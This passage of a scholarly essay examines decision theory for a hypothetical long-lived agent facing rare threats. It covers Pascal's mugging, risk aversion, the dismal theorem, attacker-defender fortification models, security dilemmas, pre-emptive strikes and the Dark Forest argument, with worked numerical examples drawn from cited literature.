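The agent's past would matter too. If the limit applies to its whole life, an agent that has already lived for 10,000 years has received nearly all the value its life can contain. It should give up the rest of its life for a small benefit to any other cause, even if it expects the coming years to be as good as the last. If the limit applies to the whole world, the value of saving a civilisation depends on how many good lives there have been elsewhere. Wilkinson uses ancient Egypt to make this objection, and defends his version of the argument against two critics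 in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023). Beckstead and Thomas add that people in a utopia with a glorious history might have to ignore ordinary benefits to themselves and bet on an unlikely conspiracy theory that their history was secretly terrible, because the world would otherwise be too close to the limit for new benefits to matter much.

These objections are stronger against a limit on the total value of everyone's lives than against a limit on what one person can gain from living longer. But an agent that cares only about its own future doesn't need a limit to resist the stranger's demand, because the demand depends on 10^30 years that others would live.

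### Aversion to risk

An agent might instead accept that the stakes are unlimited and refuse long odds because it dislikes risk. The best-known theory of this kind is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and applies a function r to probabilities. Each outcome's weight is

r(chance of doing at least this well) − r(chance of doing better).

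If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives more weight to bad outcomes and less to good ones. It would value a 50% chance of 100 good years the same as a certain 25 good years.

Weighting probabilities by a function r does not rule out fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, the value of a chance p of gaining utility u is r(p) × u, which grows without limit as u grows. If r(p) = p², a 10^−20 chance of a reward has a weight of 10^−40, so Pascal's mugger only has to promise a larger reward.

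If a threatened attack is the worst outcome and has probability q, a risk-averse agent gives it a weight of 1 − (1 − q)², or about 2q when q is small. The agent should therefore pay roughly twice as much to prevent the attack as it would under expected utility. A mugger would do better to threaten such an agent with a loss than to offer it a reward.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses the same theory to reach an alarming conclusion about humanity's survival. He considers four possible futures and counts a year of extraordinarily happy human life as one unit of utility.

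| Future | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A billion years of great happiness | 1 in 100,000 | 10^19 |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | about 99% | 10^11 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10^4 |
| A billion years of great misery | 1 in 10 million | −10^19 |

Preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their current probabilities. Under expected utility, this is a great benefit because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But someone with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5 values an even chance of 100 units at about 35. For them, the happy future has a weight of one in 32 million and the miserable one a weight of one in 6.7 million. Pettigrew concludes that someone this averse to risk should prefer to bring extinction closer.

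The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the miserable future were a quarter as likely, the same person should try to prevent extinction. Pettigrew acknowledges this, but notes that greater aversion to risk would restore his conclusion. One reader doubted that a miserable future was even as likely as Pettigrew assumed, since people could escape it by suicide. Pettigrew answered that people often go on living when their lives are not worth living.

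For a single agent, the argument depends on whether anything could be worse than death. If an attacker might capture the agent and torture it for a million years, risk aversion may count against precautions that only prolong the agent's life, and in favour of those that prevent capture. If the agent can always end its own life, death is the worst outcome, and risk aversion supports precautions that protect the agent.

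A long-lived agent also has many opportunities to take risks, so good and bad luck should tend to even out. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when we consider a long series of decisions together, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to maximise expected value every time. For example, someone might prefer a certain 36 units to an even chance of 100. But a thousand such gambles would produce about 50,000 units, give or take a few thousand, while the safe option would produce 36,000. Few people who considered the whole series would choose the safe option every time.

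The argument supports ordinary gambles more than extreme ones. An agent that took one gamble a day, each with a 10^−20 chance of a reward, would wait about 270 million billion years, on average, to win. Even if it took one every second for 100,000 years, its chance of ever winning would be only about one in 30 million. Monton makes a related point about humans, who live once and not for very long. Wilkinson accepts that this point has some force when people choose for themselves, but finds it weaker in moral decisions because so many people make them.

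Fatal risks don't average out over a lifetime, because an agent that dies from one has no later chances to make up for the loss.

### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Nobody has seen enough attacks to measure a probability of 10^−20. Such a number has to come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety of particle colliders as their main example. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

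P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The argument supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its reasoning is correct. Suppose this is 10^−12, and the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. If the catastrophe would have a one-in-a-million chance in that case, its overall probability is

10^−12 × 0.999 + 10^−6 × 0.001,

which is about 10^−9, a thousand times the original estimate. Nearly all of this comes from the possibility of error. Making the argument's own number even smaller would therefore barely affect the total, whereas an independent check of the argument might reduce it a great deal.

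Ord and his co-authors distinguish mistakes in the underlying theory, in the model built on it and in the calculation. Such mistakes do happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the American hydrogen bomb that exploded at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected a yield of about six megatons, but it produced 15 because they had not realised that one form of lithium in the bomb would add to the explosion.

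The formula does not show that every remote danger is serious. It requires an estimate of P(X | not A), and a flawed proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. If the catastrophe would still have a probability of only 10^−12 after the argument failed, the overall probability would be 10^−12 as well.

Suppose the 100,000-year agent's figure of 10^−20 for the attack comes from an argument that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that the risk is one in a million if the argument is wrong. The overall probability is then about 10^−9, a hundred billion times the original figure. Preventing a one-off attack of that probability is still worth only about 53 minutes of the agent's life. If the attack had that probability every year, the agent should give up at most 0.01% of its yearly welfare to prevent it.

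The correction makes the stranger's story about the civilisation harder to dismiss, because at a probability of 10^−9 the expected loss would be 10^21 good years. But the agent never had an argument for a probability as high as 10^−20. It chose a very small number because it could not justify zero. If 10^−60 would have seemed equally reasonable, the original figure of ten billion good years is almost useless for deciding what to do.

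Errors can also make a danger look larger than it is, especially when an agent searches for threats. Suppose it examines a million possible threats, of which one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of striking and the rest are harmless. The agent rates the real threat correctly but mistakenly gives the same rating to one in every thousand harmless ones. About 1,000 threats then have the high rating and only one deserves it, so a threat rated at one in a thousand has, on average, about a one-in-a-million chance of striking. The agent should look more closely at the threats on its list before it guards against them all.

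*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for the possibility that he has miscalculated his expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would help him avoid future muggings. It can help, because someone who usually overestimates the value of strange offers may do better with a firm policy of refusing them than by calculating afresh each time. But if the stakes are unlimited, allowing for a known rate of error isn't enough on its own, because a mugger can offset it by promising more.

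Some people are more cautious about doubtful probabilities than about known ones, an attitude economists call ambiguity aversion. Some versions of the precautionary principle build on it. An ambiguity-averse person might prefer a known one-in-a-million risk to an unknown risk that they would, on average, also put at one in a million. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that under general conditions people with this attitude, or with the opposite one, will give up something they could have kept and gain nothing in return. If this is right, an agent should reflect its doubts in the probability it acts on and should not add a further penalty for uncertainty. Finding out more may still be worth a good deal, since the agent might learn that the risk is much higher than it thought.

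### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that uncertainty about how bad outcomes could be may outweigh every other factor in a cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much consumption a society would be willing to give up now to have one extra unit in the future, whatever happens.

Let C be future consumption, with today's level equal to one, and let η again measure how sharply the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls. An extra unit is then worth C^(−η). If the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average value of the extra unit is

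exp(−ηm + η²s²/2).

The formula gives a finite value if the society knows s. But the society has to estimate s from a limited number of past observations, so it cannot rule out a much larger value. In Weitzman's model, the probability of very large values of s falls too slowly to offset the formula's rapid growth, so the formula's average over all possible values of s is infinite. Apparently, then, the society should sacrifice almost everything today for a little more security tomorrow, even if its historical records are very long, as long as they are finite.

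As a simpler example, suppose that η is 2 and a disaster could reduce consumption to a tenth of its normal level with a probability of one in 10,000, to a hundredth with a probability of one in 100,000, and so on. At a tenth of normal consumption, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as usual, which adds 0.01 to its expected value. The next three possibilities add 0.1, 1 and 10. The sum has no limit because each disaster is a tenth as likely as the one before but makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable.

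Because people do not put an infinite value on survival, Weitzman assumed a minimum level of consumption, which he tied to the value of a statistical life. The value of the extra unit is then finite but depends heavily on that minimum. In the simple example, the extra unit is worth about two units today if the minimum is a thousandth of normal consumption, and about 1,100 if it is a millionth. Weitzman took this sensitivity as a warning about cost-benefit analyses that leave out extreme possibilities.

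William Nordhaus objected in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if extreme outcomes are likely enough and utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would pay almost anything to avoid the slightest chance of losing all its consumption, and real societies do not behave like that. The result also depends on what the society believed before it saw any data. If those beliefs rule out values of s above some maximum, the average becomes finite.

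Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of extra consumption has a limit, assigning more probability to extreme disasters does not always justify greater sacrifices. Moderately bad outcomes can matter more because they are much more likely. He also pointed out that a society faces several possible catastrophes and cannot spend nearly everything it has on each one.

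Even if the first extra unit of security had infinite value, the society might not need many. In the simple example, suppose it sets aside a reserve equal to a thousandth of its normal consumption, and the reserve will survive any disaster. Consumption can then never fall below that level, and the value of another unit drops from infinity to about 1.4 units today. This supports keeping a small, very durable reserve, but the argument fails if the disaster would destroy the reserve too.

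Death limits how much an ageless agent can lose. If its consumption falls to a millionth of normal, it will starve and lose the good years it had left, which are finite in number. If nothing worse than death can happen to it, the usual limit for a one-off threat still applies, however uncertain the agent is about the disaster's severity.

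## Fortifying against an attacker who chooses

We have assumed so far that a precaution lowers the threat hazard μ by a known amount. That works for an asteroid, but an attacker can study the defences and then decide where to strike, how hard, and whether to strike at all. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, treat this ability to adapt as the basic difference between an attack and a natural disaster. This ability changes what an agent can expect from fortification, meaning precautions that make an attack less likely to succeed without harming the possible attacker.

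### Attackers who switch targets

Suppose an agent owns a treasury worth 10 and a granary worth 8. An attacker values them as the agent does and can strike only once, and an attack on either succeeds half the time. The attacker chooses the treasury because attacking it yields 5 on average, while attacking the granary yields 4. The defender's expected loss is therefore 5.

| Chance that an attack on the treasury succeeds | Chance that an attack on the granary succeeds | Target the attacker prefers | Defender's expected loss |
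|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Treasury | 5 |
| 40% | 50% | Either | 4 |
| 10% | 50% | Granary | 4 |
| 32% | 40% | Either | 3.2 |

Hardening the treasury reduces the expected loss until attacks on it succeed only 40% of the time. If the defender hardens it further, the attacker turns to the granary, and the expected loss stays at 4. A defender who treated the attack like an asteroid heading for the treasury would wrongly expect a success rate of 10% to cut the loss to 1. To bring the expected loss below 4, the defender has to harden both buildings.

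In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) studied a defender who must divide limited resources among several sites before an attacker picks one. He found that the defender should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even if the two sides value the sites differently. If several sites are then equally attractive, the attacker strikes the one whose loss would harm the defender least. The defender can ensure this by leaving that site very slightly weaker than the others.

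Too much security in one place can do harm. Suppose the attacker values a famous statue at 10 and a power station at 8, while the defender values the statue at 2 and the power station at 10. If an attack on either target would succeed half the time, the attacker chooses the statue and the defender's expected loss is 1. If the defender protects only the statue, reducing the chance of a successful attack there to 30%, the attacker switches to the power station and the expected loss rises to 5. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) shows that any target can become "too secure" in this way, even if the defender has to guess what the attacker values. Bier adds that occasional small attacks could be a sign that a defence is working.

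Shan and Zhuang (2013) model a government facing a terrorist who may not choose targets strategically. In the treasury example, suppose there is an even chance that the attacker picks a building at random. Cutting the chance that an attack on the treasury succeeds from 40% to 20% then lowers the expected loss from 4 to 3.5, entirely because the attacker might choose at random.

Hardening targets one by one does little good when there are many. If an attacker whose preferences nobody knows chooses one of a thousand identical towns worth 10 each, and an attack succeeds half the time, the expected loss is 5. Making one town impregnable saves at most 0.005, and nothing if the attacker simply goes to another town. Halving the success rate everywhere saves 2.5, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.0025 per town. Bier finds that as the number of identical targets grows, a single defender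 should eventually leave them all undefended.

Measures that protect every target at once avoid this problem. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, considers border defence, intelligence and operations against the attackers, as well as threats that are partly natural, such as disease. A hospital that can treat plague is useful whether terrorists or rats spread it, and no attacker can redirect a natural outbreak.

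The defender can also make attacks less worthwhile. Bier gives the attacker an opportunity cost, which includes the resources an attack would use, the retaliation it might bring and any aid or goodwill the attacker would lose. If this cost is 3, the attacker gives up once the chance of success falls below 30% for the treasury and 37.5% for the granary. The expected loss then drops from 3 to zero, so the last bit of hardening achieves more than all the rest. If the cost is 6, the attacker never strikes and hardening is pointless. Bier finds more generally that raising the opportunity cost makes fortification more valuable when that cost is low and less valuable when it is high.

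Separate owners tend to spend too much on defence when they face the same attacker. A town that hardens itself makes its neighbours more likely targets, and when they harden themselves in response, some of the danger returns to the first town. Bier calls this a "security race" and shows that its total cost can grow without limit as the number of towns grows, even when a single owner of all the towns would defend none of them. Computer viruses create the opposite problem. Each clean machine protects the others, so owners are tempted to rely on one another and spend too little.

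### An arms contest between equals

The attacker may be another agent with just as much to lose. The economist Gordon Tullock's contest model describes two rivals who spend resources to win a prize worth V. If one spends x and the other y, the one who spends x wins with probability x/(x + y). Neither gets its spending back. The expected gain from spending x is

V × x/(x + y) − x.

A rival should keep spending until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. The derivative of V × x/(x + y) with respect to x is Vy/(x + y)². Setting this equal to one gives

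Vy = (x + y)², or x = √(Vy) − y.

The other rival faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount. Setting y = x gives 2x = √(Vx), so x = V/4.

Each rival spends a quarter of the prize and wins half the time, so together they use up half of it. Economists often apply such models to rent-seeking, or spending to capture wealth without creating any. *The theory of contests* surveys the field, including the resulting losses to society.

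If the prize is survival, longer lives make both sides spend more without making either safer. Two rivals with 50 good years ahead of them each spend the equivalent of 12.5 years. Two with 100,000 years ahead each spend the equivalent of 25,000, and each still has an even chance of being destroyed. They spend even more if only the survivor bears the loss, for instance by living more poorly afterwards. Each rival's expected gain is then (V − x) × x/(x + y), where V is the value of survival, x is its own spending and y is the other's, and each spends a third of V.

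Both sides would be better off if they agreed to spend a hundredth as much, or V/400 each, since their chances would still be even. But if one side kept to the agreement, the other could win 95% of the time by spending just under 5% of the prize's value. Such an agreement therefore needs inspections that catch cheating early.

The formula x = √(Vy) − y also shows how an attacker reacts to a defence of size y. As y rises from zero to V/4, the attacker spends more to overcome it. Beyond V/4, the attacker spends less as y grows, and at y = V it gives up. Zhuang and Bier find both reactions in a more general model. In Tullock's model, a larger defence makes the attack less likely to succeed even when it provokes the attacker to spend more.

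The stakes need not be equal. Suppose the agent's life is worth 10 to it, but an attacker would gain only 1 by destroying it. If neither can see the other's preparations, the agent spends 0.83 on defense and survives 91% of the time. If the agent builds its defenses first and the attacker can see them, the agent should spend 1, and the attacker will stay away. In this model, an agent that builds first should deter the attacker completely whenever its own stake is at least twice the attacker's. Living ten times as long would then give it no reason to spend more on defense, because its spending only has to match what the attacker could gain.

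In Tullock's contest, peace is unstable because if both rivals spent nothing, either could win for certain by spending the smallest amount. Each unit of spending also threatens the other rival as much as it protects the spender, which is not true of every fortification.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one agent's measures for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with ordinary life, where bars on a person's windows worry only criminals. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough to do that could also attack Germany's trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

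Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether others can tell the two apart. Defence is easier if offsetting a dollar's worth of attacking forces costs less than a dollar. If it costs 50 cents and a nervous state adds $100 worth of forces, its neighbour can restore its safety by adding $50, the nervous state answers with $25, and the additions shrink towards zero, for a combined total of $200. If it costs $1.20, each addition is larger than the last and the race never ends.

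It also matters whether existing forces do better by attacking or by waiting. In 1914 the European powers thought that attacking first would bring a quick victory, so fear of war gave them a reason to start one. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender the advantage. Jervis thinks that if the powers had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory.

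| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell defence from attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | Peaceful states can protect themselves without alarming anyone | Preparations cause alarm, but both sides can still be fairly safe |
| **Attack is easier** | Peaceful states can recognise one another, but conquest remains possible | States that only want safety have to prepare like aggressors |

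Long lives may make the security dilemma worse. Jervis expects states that value security above all else to react to even minimal threats and demand high levels of arms. An agent with 100,000 years to lose could easily behave like this. But Jervis also points out that a state able to survive a surprise attack can wait for clear evidence of danger. A backup copy or a strong wall may therefore make its owner slower to arm, which also benefits its neighbours.

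Building walls that everyone recognises as defensive may not show that an agent is peaceful. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, peaceful and aggressive states alike build defences, so observers learn little about anyone's motives. A state then has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. In Montgomery's account, states can reveal their motives safely only when others can distinguish defence from attack and neither has the advantage. This is a serious obstacle to trust but a smaller one to survival, because an agent can live safely beside a neighbour whose motives it never learns if strong walls take few resources to build.

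### Fortifications that provoke and fortifications that reassure

Forts are the clearest example of defensive arms, because they cannot occupy anyone else's territory. Armies that fight well only on their own soil are defensive for the same reason. Jervis also includes systems that warn of an attack and barriers that slow an invader. Russia, for example, used a broader railway gauge than its neighbours, which made it harder for an invading army to bring up supplies.

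Even forts can alarm other countries. In 1932 Germany complained that France's forts were offensive, since forts along a frontier can shelter an army preparing to cross it. Four years later, Germany's foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications kept France out. Fortifying its western border would leave Germany freer to act in the east. Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973 likewise depended on air defences that covered the battlefield.

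A neighbour therefore needs to consider what the owner of a wall could do from behind it. A shield that blocked all retaliation would be especially alarming, because its owner could attack without fear. Jervis counts the treaty against anti-ballistic missiles among the few agreements that ban weapons useful for attacking. A hardened silo is much more reassuring because it protects a missile from a surprise attack, so the owner has no need to fire early in a crisis.

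Leaving something unfortified can also reassure a rival. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, except Hawaii. Without protected bases, an American fleet would have found it harder to attack Japan. Japan's smaller navy could have taken the Philippines but would have struggled to go much further.

People who build defences easily overlook how those defences appear to others. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, said that any nation which thought the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, anyone who objects to a defence must be planning an attack. Jervis also warns against the opposite mistake, which Britain made when it took Hitler for a leader with limited grievances and tried to satisfy him.

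### Walls, dispersal, concealment and retaliation

A wall can deter attackers because they can see it, but Bier notes that they might also infer which targets are valuable from what the defender protects. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines the dilemma of a defender who alone knows that a site is weak. Strengthening the site helps if an attack comes, but may reveal the weakness and make an attack there more likely.

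Walls also become obsolete. Jervis cites histories of warfare in which European fortresses were strong from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth, became weak when firearms spread in the late fifteenth, and regained much of their strength in the seventeenth. Heavy mobile artillery then favoured attackers in the nineteenth century, trenches favoured defenders in the First World War, and mechanised armies favoured attackers in the Second. At that rate, the advantage would shift between attackers and defenders several hundred times in 100,000 years. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue, but the agent should not expect to build its wall only once. If a wall completely stops a one-in-a-million yearly threat but lasts only 200 years, it is worth about 18 good years to the 100,000-year agent, whereas a permanent one is worth 9,100.

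Dispersal copes better with such changes, since a weapon that defeats one kind of shelter may not defeat the others. It also keeps working over time if the agent replaces lost copies and gradually adds more. But an attacker will look for a common-mode risk, a weakness that all the sites share. Suppose an agent has five sites and an attack on each has an independent 50% chance of success. Attacking all five at once has about a 3% chance of destroying the agent. If the sites are identical and one method defeats either all of them or none, the chance is 50%.

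An agent that spreads out for safety may look expansionist to others. Its new outposts can also need protection. Jervis quotes the British politician Arthur Balfour, who complained that the "gateways of India" that Britain had to guard were getting further and further away from India. Over tens of thousands of years, distant copies of the agent may develop different aims and come to fear one another.

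Concealment works best when a defender cannot protect everything. If an airline has one armed guard for ten flights and announces which flight the guard is on, a hijacker will choose another. If the airline keeps it secret, the hijacker has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the guard. In Bier's model, however, openness is usually better, because a defender acting openly can choose the same defences it would have chosen in secret, or choose others that may deter or redirect the attacker. A hidden wall does not deter attackers, and neighbours who discover it may wonder what else its owner has hidden.

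Secrecy is also hard to maintain for very long. If the chance of discovery is one in 10,000 a year, the 100,000-year agent has only about a 9% chance of dying before anyone finds it. This is a problem for civilisations that hide because they fear others will attack first, as in the Dark Forest argument. An agent that cannot move cannot hide again once it has been found.

Retaliation deters an attacker through the threat of harm, so it is not fortification. Others have to know about the threat, and it may frighten them even if its owner never intends to attack. But it can be cheap; when Jervis wrote, the United States was spending less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct nuclear attack. He regarded the result as equivalent to an advantage for defence, because both superpowers could keep enough weapons to retaliate after a first strike and neither gained by attacking first.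 Submarines are well suited to retaliation because a rival can know they exist without knowing where they are.

Retaliation deters less well if the victim cannot tell who attacked, a problem that Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) discuss in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. It is also useless against an attacker with nothing to lose. For a long-lived agent, accidents may matter even more. If a system of mutual threats has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of accidentally causing a fatal war, it cuts the agent's life expectancy from 100,000 years to about 9,100. The risk of the attack it was meant to prevent would have cut it only to about 90,900.

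The historical record is too short to show that such systems are safe enough. The United States and its nuclear-armed rivals have avoided nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but they would have had about a 46% chance of doing so even if the risk had been 1% every year. If the yearly chance of an attack is one in a million, the agent could justify threatening retaliation only if it believed that the threat had a smaller yearly chance of causing a fatal accident.

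### Why mistrust lasts and how it might end

Two peaceful agents may still prepare for war because neither knows that the other is peaceful. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two sides that each choose between a peaceful and a hostile action. A "bad" side is always hostile, while a "normal" side prefers peace if the other side is peaceful. A normal side gets 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual hostility. It gets g, which is less than 1, if it is hostile towards a peaceful opponent, and it loses l if it is peaceful towards a hostile one. When both sides act at once, peace between normal sides is possible only if each puts the chance that the other is bad no higher than

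(1 − g)/(1 − g + l).

If g is 0.5 and l is 1, this limit is one in three. If l is 100, the limit is about 0.5%, so each side must be at least 99.5% sure that the other is normal. A long-lived agent may be in this position if a surprise attack would end its life but an open conflict would only do limited damage. Anything that helps it survive a surprise attack, such as a distant backup, lowers l and lets it stay peaceful with less trust. If open conflict would be just as deadly, a longer life raises the stakes of every outcome together, so it need not change the limit.

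Moving in turn can make peace easier. Suppose one side moves first and the other sees what it did, but has a 5% chance of mistaking a peaceful action for a hostile one. With g at 0.5 and l at 1, the side that moves first can now act peacefully if it thinks the chance of a bad opponent is below 47%. By acting peacefully, it can usually show a normal opponent that it is normal too. If mistakes are common enough, however, moving in turn makes peace harder.

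The effect of mistakes over many encounters depends on who knows about them. If each side always learns how its actions looked to the other, two normal sides eventually discover each other's character and settle into peace. If these perceptions are private, the two may become trapped in conflict forever, because a side that behaved peacefully and then meets hostility cannot tell whether the other side is bad or misread its actions. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this can happen even when mistakes are very rare.

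They also consider sides that remember only the most recent encounter, in which case conflict comes in cycles. After enough encounters, almost any two sides would have fallen into conflict by accident, so a normal side can infer little about its opponent from the conflict and tries peace again. An ageless agent that remembers every old injury might therefore stay in a conflict that generations that forget would abandon.

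That comparison is less discouraging than it seems, because the model assumes each side cares only about the current encounter. An agent with 100,000 years ahead should be willing to take a moderate risk to find out whether its opponent wants peace, since it could benefit from peace for so long. The permanent trap is more plausible if a single failed attempt could be fatal.

Messages can help before a conflict begins. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2026) model two groups whose members live for two periods and carry a single, possibly mistaken, impression of the past. In *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, they add private reassurances that require a sacrifice from the sender. If the sacrifice is too small, bad groups imitate the reassurance and it persuades nobody, and if it is too large, nobody sends it. Between those extremes, normal members sometimes send it after an encounter that seemed hostile,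 and conflict starts less often.

In Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, private reassurance does not shorten a conflict that has already started. The conflict ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens in 5% of encounters, a conflict lasts 20 encounters on average. Leaks create a public record, which can lead to permanent peace after a visible success or permanent conflict after a visible failure. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public is ready to forgive after one successful attempt. Their assumptions suit states with changing leaders better than a single agent with a long memory.

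Jervis recommends inspections and dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Long-lived rivals are unusually well suited to this approach. If they each destroyed 1% of their remaining weapons every year and checked each other's progress, 99% would be gone in about 460 years, which is less than half a percent of the 100,000 years they expect to live. A rival that skipped a year's reduction would gain an advantage of only about 1% before the other found out and stopped.

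## Attacking first as a precaution

An agent that fears an attack can also try to destroy the possible attacker. Its strike is pre-emptive if the agent expects the other side to attack soon, and preventive if the agent expects the other side to become more dangerous later. Either kind of strike may kill someone who would never have attacked.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Suppose a homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot first because he thinks the other is frightened enough to shoot. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether such fears could compound through a "multiplier" effect, turning a small chance of attack into a large one even between two rational players who understood their predicament. The situation is now often called a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher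 Thomas Hobbes.

The table gives one side's payoffs in a simple version. The other side's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 100 | 0 |
| **This side strikes** | 90 | 30 |

Both sides like peace best. Striking costs a side 10 if the other would have waited, but saves it 30 if the other strikes. If q is the chance that the other side strikes, striking is better when

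30q > 10(1 − q),

which means when q is above 25%. If each side puts the chance higher than that, both strike and get 30, although both could have had 100. Their fears then turn out to be justified. Trust would have justified itself in the same way, since neither side gains by striking an opponent that waits. Game theorists call war the risk-dominant outcome here, because a player who thought the other equally likely to strike or wait would do better to strike.

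More generally, let R be the payoff when both wait, T the payoff from striking alone, P the payoff when both strike, and S the payoff from waiting while the other strikes. The limit is then (R − T)/(R − T + P − S). Setting R to 1 and P to 0 gives Acemoglu and Wolitzky's limit on mistrust.

Fears can compound if some agents are more nervous than others. Suppose everyone knows that 10% of possible opponents always strike, and that another 20% are nervous and strike if they think the chance of attack is above 8%. The remaining 70% have the payoffs in the table. The nervous agents strike because the chance of attack is already 10%. That raises it to 30%, so everyone else strikes too and war is certain. If only 10% of opponents were nervous, the chance of attack would stop at 20%, and the other 80% would wait.

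A long life can make an agent much more willing to strike first. Suppose striking uses up the equivalent of 10 good years, whatever the agent's lifespan. If the other side strikes, an agent that waits will die, but one that strikes at the same time has a 30% chance of surviving. An agent with 50 good years ahead should then strike only if it puts the chance of attack above 67%, while an agent with 100,000 should strike if the chance is above one in 3,000.

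The second figure is so low because the example assumes that attacking a peaceful opponent is safe. If doing so carries a 1% risk of death, the 100,000-year agent's limit rises to 3.3%. No agent's limit falls below 3.2%, however long it expects to live, because a longer life raises what the agent could lose by striking as well as by waiting.

### The Dark Forest argument

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) applies similar reasoning to the whole universe, comparing civilisations to hunters who creep through a dark forest and shoot anyone they find. The argument has five premises.

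1. A civilisation's first need is to survive.
2. Civilisations keep expanding, but the universe contains a fixed amount of matter.
3. No civilisation can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful.
4. A weak civilisation may advance suddenly and become dangerous.
5. A civilisation that knows where another lives can destroy it at little risk to itself.

A civilisation should therefore hide, and should destroy any other it finds. This conclusion depends on premise 5, which isn't among the novel's axioms. Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because a fixed supply of matter creates little conflict while most of it is unclaimed.

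Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, defend something close to premise 3. They challenge the usual assumption, among people who hope to contact extraterrestrials, that each side could decode the other's messages. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from their use in a context. Someone living among speakers of an unknown language can learn it by seeing what people do as they talk, but signals from another star provide no such context. Without communication, they argue, fear may push both sides into the risk-dominant choice and destroy them both. They conclude that it would be dangerous to spread knowledge of where another civilisation lives.

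They take the game from the Cold War. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) quotes their caution that it "might be premature" to conclude that humans should strike first.

Their argument about language also depends on how much time the two sides have. They rule out meaningful interaction "over timescales relevant to us". An exchange with a civilisation 50 light years away takes a century, which is too long for a human, but the 100,000-year agent could expect to complete about a thousand exchanges. It could offer something, watch the response and try again. Long-lived agents therefore have a better chance of learning to understand each other, if neither strikes in the first few centuries.

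The civilisations in the Dark Forest argument need not be biological. Naudé (2023) argues in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* that any advanced civilisation humans meet will probably be an artificial general intelligence, and gives the Dark Forest argument as one of two reasons to consider it an existential risk.

### Simulated civilisations

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated pairs of civilisations. Each civilisation's technology grows along an S-shaped curve at its own speed, and better technology lets it observe and attack others further away. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation can attack, hide or do nothing. An attack succeeds at once if the target is within reach and weaker than the attacker. A civilisation destroyed this way gets a reward of −1. Attacking has its own positive or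 negative reward, which mainly represents how the attacker feels about destroying others.

About half of all actions were attacks when attacking brought a reward, about a quarter when it brought neither a reward nor a cost, and very few when it had a cost.

Kuusela and Roy then looked at a strong civilisation that may soon fall behind a weaker one. In some runs, the strong civilisation expected its rival to act at random. In others, it expected the rival to reason about its own interests, though the rival itself expected others to act at random.

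| Cost of attacking | What the strong civilisation believes about its rival | How often the strong civilisation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The rival acts at random, or reasons and has the same costs | Always |
| 0.1 | The rival acts at random | More often, the surer it is that the rival will overtake it |
| 0.1 | The rival reasons and also has a cost of 0.1 | Never |
| 0.1 | The rival reasons, and has an even chance of having no cost | Up to about 23% of the time |

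The strong civilisation in the third row knows that its rival would gain nothing by attacking, once the rival had pulled ahead. In the last row, it cannot rule out that the rival would attack because doing so carried no loss, so it sometimes strikes first, even though it would prefer not to destroy anyone. The weaker civilisation also hides 30% to 50% of the time in that case, but almost never when both know that an attacker would lose something by attacking.

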